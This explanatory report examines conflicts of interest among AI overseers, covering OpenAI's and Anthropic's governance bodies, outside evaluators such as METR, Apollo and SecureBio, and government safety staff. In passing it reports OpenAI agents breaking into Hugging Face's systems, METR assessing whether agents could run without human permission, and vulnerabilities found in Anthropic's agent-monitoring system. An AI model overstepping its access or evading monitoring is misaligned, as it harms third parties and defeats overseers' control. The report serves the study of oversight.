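Taylor co-founded and runs Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, and has said he would recuse himself where its interests and OpenAI's overlap. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests models for security weaknesses and sells its services to AI developers. His experience with such weaknesses is a good qualification for his committee, but his firm's potential customers include the company he oversees and its rivals.

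Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calls the Foundation's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the non-profit has ever imposed its values on the business. The obvious counterexample is November 2023, when the non-profit's board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. But the aftermath supports Weissman. Employees, many of whom held equity in OpenAI, revolted, and investors applied pressure. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Directors with no financial interest in a company can therefore still be forced to give way to employees and investors who have one.

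### Anthropic: trustees who own nothing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees and holds a special share that carries the right to elect directors but has no economic value. The trustees hold no equity and take no part of the profits, and Anthropic pays them "only for their time and service". These restrictions go further than any rule in Delaware law or on the stock exchanges, and they are meant to prevent a conflict that those rules miss, a personal stake in the company's profits.

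The Trust's power to elect directors grew in stages, and since February 2026 it has covered four of the board's seven seats. In late October the Trust had filled three of them, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth was vacant, and Jay Kreps, an earlier director, had resigned in May. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) presumes that he resigned because of a conflict of interest.

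The trustees' promise to own nothing does not extend to the directors they choose, and listed companies commonly pay directors partly in shares. The directors who oversee the company may well have a financial interest in it, even though the trustees who chose them do not.

Trustees also choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). They must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before making an appointment. One seat is vacant, and the current trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

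A ban on shares does not address the prospect of a job at the company, as that vacancy illustrates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nobody has shown that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But a trustee who might want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management, and any cooling-off rule the Trust has did not prevent this move. Other trustees have left to avoid conflicts. Jason Matheny, for example, resigned in December 2023 because the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he ran, might have clashed with the role.

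Anthropic's charitable giving could create a second tie. The company has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund, which will give money to philanthropic organisations. Two of the four trustees run non-profits. A grant from the fund to either non-profit would give it an institutional conflict, even though the trustee who runs it would still own no shares.

### What the listing changed

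Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

The listing kept the Trust's four seats and gave the founders more control over the other three. Previously, the holders of common shares elected two directors and outside investors elected one. Now a general vote decides all three, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes through a single share with no economic value. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) therefore describes Anthropic as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq doesn't require a controlled company to have a majority of independent directors, but it does require an independent audit committee.

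The Trust's four-seat majority is less secure than it seems. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, explains that when the Trust fills one particular seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of the company's employees. Without that seat the Trust has only three of the seven, so employees, many of whom own shares, would then decide whether the disinterested trustees get their majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

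Amazon and Google are both large suppliers to Anthropic and large shareholders in it. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, not counting extra shares that the banks could sell. These shares carry no general vote, so neither company can use them to elect directors. But Zinner notes that suppliers have separate contractual rights, such as a say in when Anthropic can draw on financing. There is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to press for faster releases.

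The listing has improved disclosure. Before the filing, the Trust's terms were largely secret, a complaint made in both loops's post and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article. The prospectus now sets out how trustees take and keep their posts. Directors of a listed company must also report their trades in its shares within two business days. Outsiders will be able to see what Hastings or Narasimhan stands to gain from a rise in the share price, but they still cannot see this for directors of a private developer.

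The prospectus is much less clear about who would stop the release of a dangerous model. In it, Anthropic says the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a release. The trustees can advise against it, but if the company goes ahead, their main recourse is to replace directors, which would probably take longer than the launch.

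### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers appear to have no comparable body. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations in which founders hold most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares this arrangement with Anthropic's new share classes, and the comparison is fair for the three seats that Anthropic's founders control. Google's AI unit, DeepMind, spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Meta funds an Oversight Board through a trust, but that board rules on social media posts, not on AI model releases. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status in 2024.

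These companies' independent directors may be able to stop a release. But they would have to do it as ordinary directors, many of them shareholders, and the founders they opposed can generally outvote everyone else at the next board election.

### Can such an overseer be disinterested?

Anthropic pays the trustees who oversee it, and OpenAI's committee belongs to a charity whose wealth is OpenAI stock. The argument that both can still be disinterested is stronger than it first seems. Someone has to pay overseers, and a fee for their time doesn't depend on when a model is released. Bernanke and Stubbs had distinguished careers before they joined the Trust and hardly depend on its fees. If OpenAI's shares double, the Foundation's gains go to medical research or another charitable purpose rather than to Kolter or any other individual there.

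Owning shares in OpenAI gives the Foundation a reason to be careful, because a catastrophe caused by an OpenAI model might wipe out most of its endowment. But the Foundation can lose no more than its shares are worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. It would also lose money from a delay much sooner than from a catastrophe. If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $6.5 billion on paper at the 2025 valuation, and its directors would have to explain the loss to people expecting grants.

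Paying Anthropic's trustees a flat fee may not make them neutral, just as it did not make the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment neutral. The comparison is imperfect, because those advisers had a client to help, while the trustees' job is to weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. But the trustees work closely with Anthropic's leaders, advise them on major decisions and consult them about new trustees. Frazier calls choosing five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

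Overseers with no financial stake in a company also pose risks, because they lose no money if they run it badly and outsiders may find them hard to remove. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. According to the paper, such directors can hurt investors and still achieve the opposite of what they intended. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors.

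Anthropic's trustees are closer to being financially disinterested than the OpenAI Foundation is. The trustees' remaining conflicts, which come from fees, future jobs and familiarity, are milder, and a cooling-off period would address at least one of them. The Foundation has a serious institutional conflict even if every member of its safety committee is scrupulous. However, if a model looked dangerous just before launch, Kolter's committee could order OpenAI to halt the launch, while Anthropic's trustees have no clear power to do the same.

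The OpenAI Foundation could reduce its conflict of interest and still appoint directors, because its right to do so does not appear to depend on its 26 percent stake. It could sell the shares gradually and invest the proceeds outside AI. But its charities would miss out on any later rise in the share price, and buyers would presumably wonder why the body best placed to judge OpenAI's safety was selling.

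## What conflicts do outside evaluators face?

The leading third-party evaluators refuse fees that depend on the result, and some bar staff who own a developer's shares from evaluating that developer. Their remaining conflicts are mostly institutional. Every evaluator needs the developer's cooperation, many also need its money, and the developer can withdraw both after a report it dislikes. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, take opposite approaches to funding from developers.

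### METR: donations and free tokens

METR is a non-profit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies. Its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office.

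METR also turns down donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, had earlier described METR as open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes sense because much of an employee's wealth may be shares in the company METR is evaluating. But the ban, as worded, covers employees, so a former employee who kept the shares could apparently still donate.

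METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in the relevant assessment report. If Ruth worked there, METR would first try to remove the conflict, for example by giving the test to a colleague. If it could not, it would disclose her shares in the report, where the developer's board would see them. Because the policy says "where possible", METR can decide how much inconvenience a conflict justifies. A small organisation with few specialists could therefore end up usually disclosing conflicts rather than mitigating them.

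METR says independent funding has let it pursue the most promising research and helps keep its work accurate. A donor with no stake in a model's launch will not cut METR's budget over a report that delayed the launch.

The weak point is the "significant free tokens" that METR accepts from developers. Tokens are the units companies use to measure and bill the use of their models. METR needs some of them to test a model at all, but it also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for. If Ruth's employer used $500,000 worth of free tokens a year to write its software, the developer would be subsidizing it by that amount and could stop at any time.

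Refusing company money also makes it harder to hire. Barnes wrote that METR needs to recruit excellent researchers to grow, and that fundraising limits recruitment, especially given what AI companies now pay. An evaluator who could earn far more at a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR's funding rules cannot remove that reason and may strengthen it.

### Apollo Research: a market-rate fee

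Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly pursue aims of their own, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should follow the example of larger, established industries, where assessors are paid for their work. It allows that other mechanisms may become promising once the field is more mature.

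Apollo has published four rules. It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome. Outside its evaluation contracts, it accepts no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation. It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

A fee for a defined piece of work can be compared with what other clients pay, but a grant for "general research" has no obvious price. Without the rule on grants, a developer could pay Apollo an ordinary fee and then reward a lenient report with a $2 million grant six months later.

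Apollo's rules do not cover repeat business. Suppose an evaluation firm has four clients that each pay $500,000 a year, and one leaves because of a harsh report. The firm loses a quarter of its income, even though no contract tied the fee to the finding. The published recusal rule also sets no threshold for a financial interest and does not specify who decides. If the person recused for owning shares runs the organisation, the colleague who takes over the test still works for that person.

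In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can have shareholders. It bans investments from the organisations it evaluates, but the ban as worded would still allow a venture fund with a large stake in a developer to invest in Apollo.

METR's model reduces financial influence more, while Apollo's is easier to expand because its fees grow with the work. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and so could easily become financially dependent on the companies they judge. This risk is greater for Apollo's model, but donations can also stop.

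A ban on outcome-based fees is probably not enough to prevent bias, since the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment favoured the company even though they earned nothing by it. It is unknown whether an evaluator that the company invites but does not pay would show the same bias, because the experiment had no such group.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1 in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, the think tank RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could help someone cause a biological disaster. Evaluators therefore drafted the rules they now follow, which is common in young professions and gives them an interest in writing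 rules they can already meet.

AEF-1's recusal rule, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, applies when an evaluator or an immediate family member directly holds equity in the company. Ruth could not test the model while she owned her $40,000 of shares, and giving them to her husband would not change that. Shares held through a broad index fund would presumably not count as direct holdings, a distinction that matters more now that Anthropic is listed.

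The other conditions mostly concern the agreement between the evaluator and the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises what AEF-1 requires on access and autonomy, and SecureBio has published an account of how it meets each part of the standard.

| Part of AEF-1 | What it asks for | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | At least open-ended queries to the model and ideally access to its internals, with enough computing power and time for exploratory tests | It tests versions close to the planned release, asks for versions without safety filters, and states publicly if its access was insufficient |
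| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators minimise conflicts, with recusal for directly held equity | It discloses whether a company funded the work, refuses funding that depends on results, and lets no developer control its work financially or organisationally |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of results | It chooses the methods and writes its own report, which the developer sees early so that it can point out confidential business information |
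| Transparency | The evaluator describes its methods and results openly | It lists the tests, settings and model versions, and how long it had access |
| Sensitive information | The evaluator protects information that is dangerous or confidential | It withholds hazardous biology and protected intellectual property, and states whether the gaps materially affect its conclusions |

AEF-1 evidently does not forbid developers from paying evaluators. SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no money for others, so its practice falls between METR's and Apollo's. Readers have to check each report to learn which arrangement applied.

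SecureBio's rule on redactions is probably the most useful of these in practice. Developers have a legitimate reason to remove trade secrets from a report, but they could use redactions to remove embarrassing results too, so SecureBio does not allow them to conceal a model's performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that the company cannot quote its findings out of context.

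AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, which limits how well it can address longer-term pressure. Ruth's employer might have full access and complete control of its report this spring and still worry that the developer won't invite it back in the autumn. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard assumes an evaluator has enough access to be assessed.

### FrontierMath and a funder that could not be named

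The case of Epoch AI, a research non-profit, shows what can go wrong when an evaluator's contract restricts disclosure. In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. Epoch's paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support for the project until around then.

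Few people noticed the acknowledgement until a LessWrong post in January 2025. Some mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training its models on them.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch also began building a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

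Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that the money changed how Epoch wrote or scored them. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent, lower than in OpenAI's own test in December. That gap is not evidence of cheating, because OpenAI tested a different version and probably let it use more computing power.

The late disclosure still did harm. Mathematicians had no chance to decide whether to help a project that OpenAI funded, and for several weeks readers thought the test was more independent than it was. SecureBio now discloses funding in every public report and keeps a private set of test tasks that it shares with no outside organisation, and these two practices would have prevented most of this harm. An evaluator cannot disclose its funding in every report if its funder can forbid it, so it needs to insist on disclosure before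 signing a contract.

### Why access matters even without money

Suppose Ruth has sold her shares, and her employer, like METR, takes no money from the developer. The developer has been giving her three weeks with each new model before launch. After she writes a harsh report, it gives her five days with the next one and says the schedule is tight. That may be true, but Ruth now knows that another harsh report might mean less time for testing, and she will remember this the next time she has to decide whether a break-in that followed a hint should count.

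Outside evaluators can replace a developer's funding more easily than they can replace access to its models. If the developer stops paying, a foundation or a government can pay instead, but nobody else can supply an unreleased model. Developers still grant most of this access voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the words "where appropriate" in describing its members' approach to third-party assessments.

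Adan and colleagues consider this kind of dependence in their test of independence. They ask whether evaluators can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue their work from one model to the next, and probe a system aggressively without risking their access. When they classify who controls an evaluator's resources, they count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for the period it covers, but a provider's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that measure, METR has more control over its donations than over its tokens.

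One study applied a test of whether evaluators could carry on without other people's resources to twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own evaluations but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the definitions, since an evaluator that relies on someone else's resources will struggle to pass this test. The projects were also very different from the pre-release testing that METR and Apollo do. The study is more useful for its questions than as a measurement of how often dependence changes findings.

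Developers need evaluators too. A company that wants the public to believe its safety claims gains little from an assessor known to be compliant, and dropping a respected one after a critical report would look bad. This restrains companies most when outsiders can see that an evaluator has been dropped. They may not notice if the evaluator signed a confidentiality agreement, or if the company only grants less time and fewer versions of the model. A legal duty to undergo audits would help only if it also guaranteed access, because otherwise a company could comply by choosing an undemanding auditor.

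### The terms of METR's work in 2026

The best evidence of how access affects an evaluator comes from METR itself. In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR published the results in May.

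METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Before approving any of its non-public information for the report, a company could leave the project without anyone announcing that it had done so.
- Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could have it redacted or anonymised. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
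- No company had the right to approve the final report. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval, so dropping that requirement was an improvement. The most troubling term allowed companies to withdraw without readers knowing. All four companies named in the report stayed to the end, but a fifth could have started and left. If companies with worse problems are more likely to leave, a series of such reports would make the industry look safer than it is.

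METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. It cited this need as a reason for offering the silent exit and for setting "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

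Leaving out weak and marginal claims is normally good editing, but if METR removed weak criticisms and kept equally weak compliments, the report could mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. Outsiders cannot check whether METR applied the same standard to both, because they never see the claims it removed.

Commenting on METR's summary of its pilot, one reader wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", and called this a structural limit of voluntary evaluation. METR had already acknowledged in the summary that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and had called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public, but it stood by its conclusions. METR's candour is a good reason to trust its account, but the same terms would protect a company just as well if the evaluator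 were less candid.

METR's next major engagement started from a stronger position. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR took no fee, but it used credits from OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact material from the report.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow inquiry. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the model involved or directly access relevant data about the company's infrastructure. They had so much material that they had to delegate a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

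Charnock and colleagues also object to one-off reviews in general, because developers may be more willing to commission them when they expect good news. That objection is weaker here, since the break-in was already bad news and OpenAI was under pressure to explain it. The limits on access are a bigger problem, because even an evaluator that accepts no money can reach a misleadingly mild conclusion if the company controls which records the evaluator sees. The case for going ahead anyway is that six days inside OpenAI gave the public more information than OpenAI's own account would have. This is a fair defence of a first inquiry, provided that readers do not mistake it for a full one.

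### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. METR tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

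In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators continuously. They would have desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. These promises could reduce one form of dependence, because an evaluator with a standing right of access does not have to negotiate for each model. But the promises are voluntary, and a company can usually withdraw access it has granted voluntarily.

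Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 18 September, with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess whether the models are aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

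Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it also says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The fee is probably not Accenture's main conflict. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue. A small non-profit with one large client would be far more dependent on that client.

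Accenture's other business is a greater concern. It earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt both companies' sales. Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluation. It probably will, but that knowledge comes from the same work that creates the conflict.

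In October Anthropic added METR as an evaluator. It has started giving METR employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to meet the financial requirement. METR can meet it because it takes no fee, but its free tokens make its operational independence less clear.

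The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for embedded work. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts, accept no payment that depends on the outcome, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer. Accenture's arrangement seems not to meet the last condition. Having several evaluators offers some protection, since METR could publicly contradict Accenture, but only if both examine the same things.

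Evaluators who work inside the company also face conflicts that remote testers do not. An evaluator who eats lunch with the safety team for a year may find it harder to write that the team failed. The company can easily spot a talented evaluator and offer them a job. If the evaluator keeps notes on a company laptop, the company may be able to read them before the report is written. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much company control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine independence, although they favour company-managed devices for security.

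One proposal is that embedded evaluators rotate between assessments and that colleagues who are not embedded periodically review their findings. Rotation is harder to arrange because a replacement needs time to learn the company's systems, and there may be no replacement to send. Review looks easier to introduce now because it takes only a few days of a colleague's time.

They also raise the option of a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins the developer or one of its competitors. Including competitors would stop Ruth from writing a harsh report to impress a rival, as well as a mild one to please the developer. It would also shut her out of most of the best-paid jobs in her field while it lasted, and her employer would have to recruit people willing to accept that on a non-profit salary.

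## What conflicts do government AI safety staff face?

Government staff who test AI models take no fees from developers, and in the United States they can go to prison for working on a matter that affects their own finances. Their remaining conflicts mostly come from other positions they hold, their investments, and the prospect of a job at a developer. Governments have usually handled these conflicts with recusals, promises to sell investments, or waivers, and outsiders have had little chance to check how well these measures worked. Staff also answer to politicians, who can pressure them over a safety finding even if nobody involved has a financial stake in the developer.

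### Paul Christiano's two posts

When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee in September 2026, he kept his post as a senior technical adviser at CAISI. He therefore helps oversee OpenAI while advising the government centre that tests its models.

According to a footnote in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The announcement does not name an official who approved the arrangement, mention an ethics ruling or state his pay. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) says he left CAISI for another Commerce Department safety office, but the Foundation lists CAISI as his current post.

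Christiano's conflict comes from his duty to the Foundation, which has a large stake in OpenAI. He wrote in the LessWrong discussion of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that he owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and owns none now. But US criminal conflict law treats an organisation's financial interests as belonging to anyone who sits on its board, so the law bars him from working on OpenAI matters at CAISI almost as if the stake were his own. This probably explains why the recusal covers every developer's models, since a damaging CAISI report on a Google model could help OpenAI.

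This may leave Christiano little useful work, because evaluating models is the centre's main job. He could presumably still advise on research, recruitment and general testing methods, but even advice on methods could affect OpenAI. For example, CAISI might have to decide how many attempts a model should get at breaking into a practice network before testers conclude that it can't. The decision would affect the results of every OpenAI model the centre tests from then on, even though it isn't an evaluation of any model and doesn't single out OpenAI. Christiano can do little technical work if he stays out of such decisions, but taking part would still let him influence how the government judges OpenAI.

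The published recusal also covers only his government job. On OpenAI's safety committee, he can judge models that CAISI has tested, and he may know things about CAISI's methods or rivals' unreleased models that other committee members do not. Federal rules forbid him to pass on or exploit confidential information, but it could still influence his votes.

Christiano dealt with an earlier conflict more strictly, even though it was milder. He used to be a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Financial News reports that he left when he joined the government in 2024. The conflict was milder because the trustees have no stake in Anthropic. His job may explain some of the difference, since in 2024 he was taking charge of the centre's safety work, and an adviser has less power to make decisions.

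A second, older tie to OpenAI comes from Christiano's time leading alignment research there from 2017 to 2021. He confirmed in the LessWrong discussion that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement. Another commenter summarised that agreement as including a promise not to disparage OpenAI and a lifelong promise not to interfere with its business relationships. Christiano disputes the legal and practical analysis behind that summary. In May 2024, about a month after he joined the government, OpenAI told former employees that it would release most of them from the non-disparagement clause. Any official who has promised not to criticise a company has a conflict when testing its products, even without owning shares, and a financial disclosure form might not reveal that conflict.

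Some AI safety researchers objected to the appointment for a different reason. One commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that the affiliation had led safety researchers to behave with less integrity, and that Christiano was in effect committing himself not to speak honestly about AI companies. Others replied that some thoughtful people can usefully give up part of their public voice to gain influence inside powerful institutions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

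He has continued to speak about AI risk since then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". In September he had put the risk of catastrophe over the next year at 4 percent. These statements are good evidence that the board seat has not silenced him on AI risk in general, but weaker evidence of how he would handle a particular OpenAI launch, which is what the safety committee decides.

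Christiano may well improve OpenAI's safety committee. But the case for keeping him at CAISI weakens as his recusal there broadens. The government would lose little by ending an advisory role that excludes him from the tests, and nobody would then have to enforce his recusal.

### Ian Hogarth's shares and Matt Clifford's job

Britain dealt with a similar problem in June 2023, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair its new AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Hogarth was a technology investor who had backed dozens of start-ups, including Anthropic. The government cleared the appointment and said that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) or safety tools for them. He kept his position at Plural, a venture capital fund, so he still had an interest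 in technology companies generally. He stayed on when the taskforce became an institute.

Selling the Anthropic shares was the right remedy because the taskforce would be testing Anthropic's models, but it may have been very expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in 2023 and at more than 400 times as much when it went public. A $100,000 holding would have grown to more than $40 million, before accounting for dilution from new shares. Few people knew in 2023 how much they would give up by selling, but anyone asked to sell now has a fair idea.

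Matt Clifford's conflict came from a job, so he could not resolve it by divesting. He had written the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. At the start of September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, a role that covers its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to keep the ARIA chair. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved measures to manage it.

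The arrangement lasted five days. MPs objected and asked to see the department's assessments, and on 7 September Clifford announced that he would step down. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford wrote that he did not want the Anthropic job to "become a distraction from ARIA's incredible work". Both could be true, and Stan points out that the same facts support either explanation.

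ARIA doesn't test frontier models, so Clifford could not have approved a dangerous one. He could have recused himself from any ARIA decision on AI funding, including its research programme on AI safety. But Anthropic was paying him to deal with governments, including the one whose agency he chaired. Even if he had recused himself, a minister meeting him about ARIA would have known that he might be back the following week for Anthropic.

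The department may have had good answers to this, but it had approved the measures before the public could examine its reasoning. Once MPs began asking questions, the quickest way to resolve the matter was for Clifford to leave. If the department had published the conditions on the day Anthropic announced the appointment, MPs could at least have debated whether they were adequate.

### The waivers for David Sacks

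David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and kept his position at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He was a special government employee, a status that lets outsiders work for the government for up to 130 days a year without giving up their private jobs. He had much more influence on AI policy and much larger investments than anyone at CAISI.

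The White House counsel's office gave him two waivers, one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI a few months later. They let him work on policies that could affect companies in which he still had a stake. In return, he had sold or begun to sell some of his holdings, including shares in large AI companies. The office applied the legal test for such waivers to his remaining holdings, which is whether the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work.

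In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It noted that his public filings omitted the value of his remaining stakes and the dates he sold others. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger", and his spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest.

The number of investments doesn't show how serious Sacks's conflict was, because many start-ups now call themselves AI companies and most of his stakes may have been tiny. But the public needed to know what the stakes were worth to check the counsel's conclusion that they were too small to matter, especially since the counsel worked for the president who had chosen Sacks. Public Citizen's *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce* finds apparent conflicts among more than one in four of the senior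 officials Trump has appointed to the department, which houses CAISI. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate influence, and its figure counts apparent conflicts, so it doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, but it does suggest that Sacks's case was not isolated.

Sacks resigned as adviser in March 2026. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he left to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and does not connect his departure with the waivers. Trump has since asked the council for a report on AI risks. Sacks may help write it, so his investments remain relevant. Federal law has a separate kind of waiver for advisory committee members.

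### Leaving for a company

Suppose Ruth leaves her non-profit for CAISI, spends a year testing a developer's models, and then gets an offer from that developer. The main US law on what she may do next is section 207 of the federal criminal code. In simplified form, it contains these bans:

| Whom it covers | What they may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Any former employee of the executive branch | Try to influence the government on someone else's behalf about a specific case, contract or similar matter that they worked on personally and substantially | Permanently |
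| Any former employee of the executive branch | The same, for specific matters that were under their official responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior officials | Try to influence their former agency on someone else's behalf about any official matter | One year |
| The most senior officials, such as cabinet members | The same, extended to top officials elsewhere in the government | Two years |

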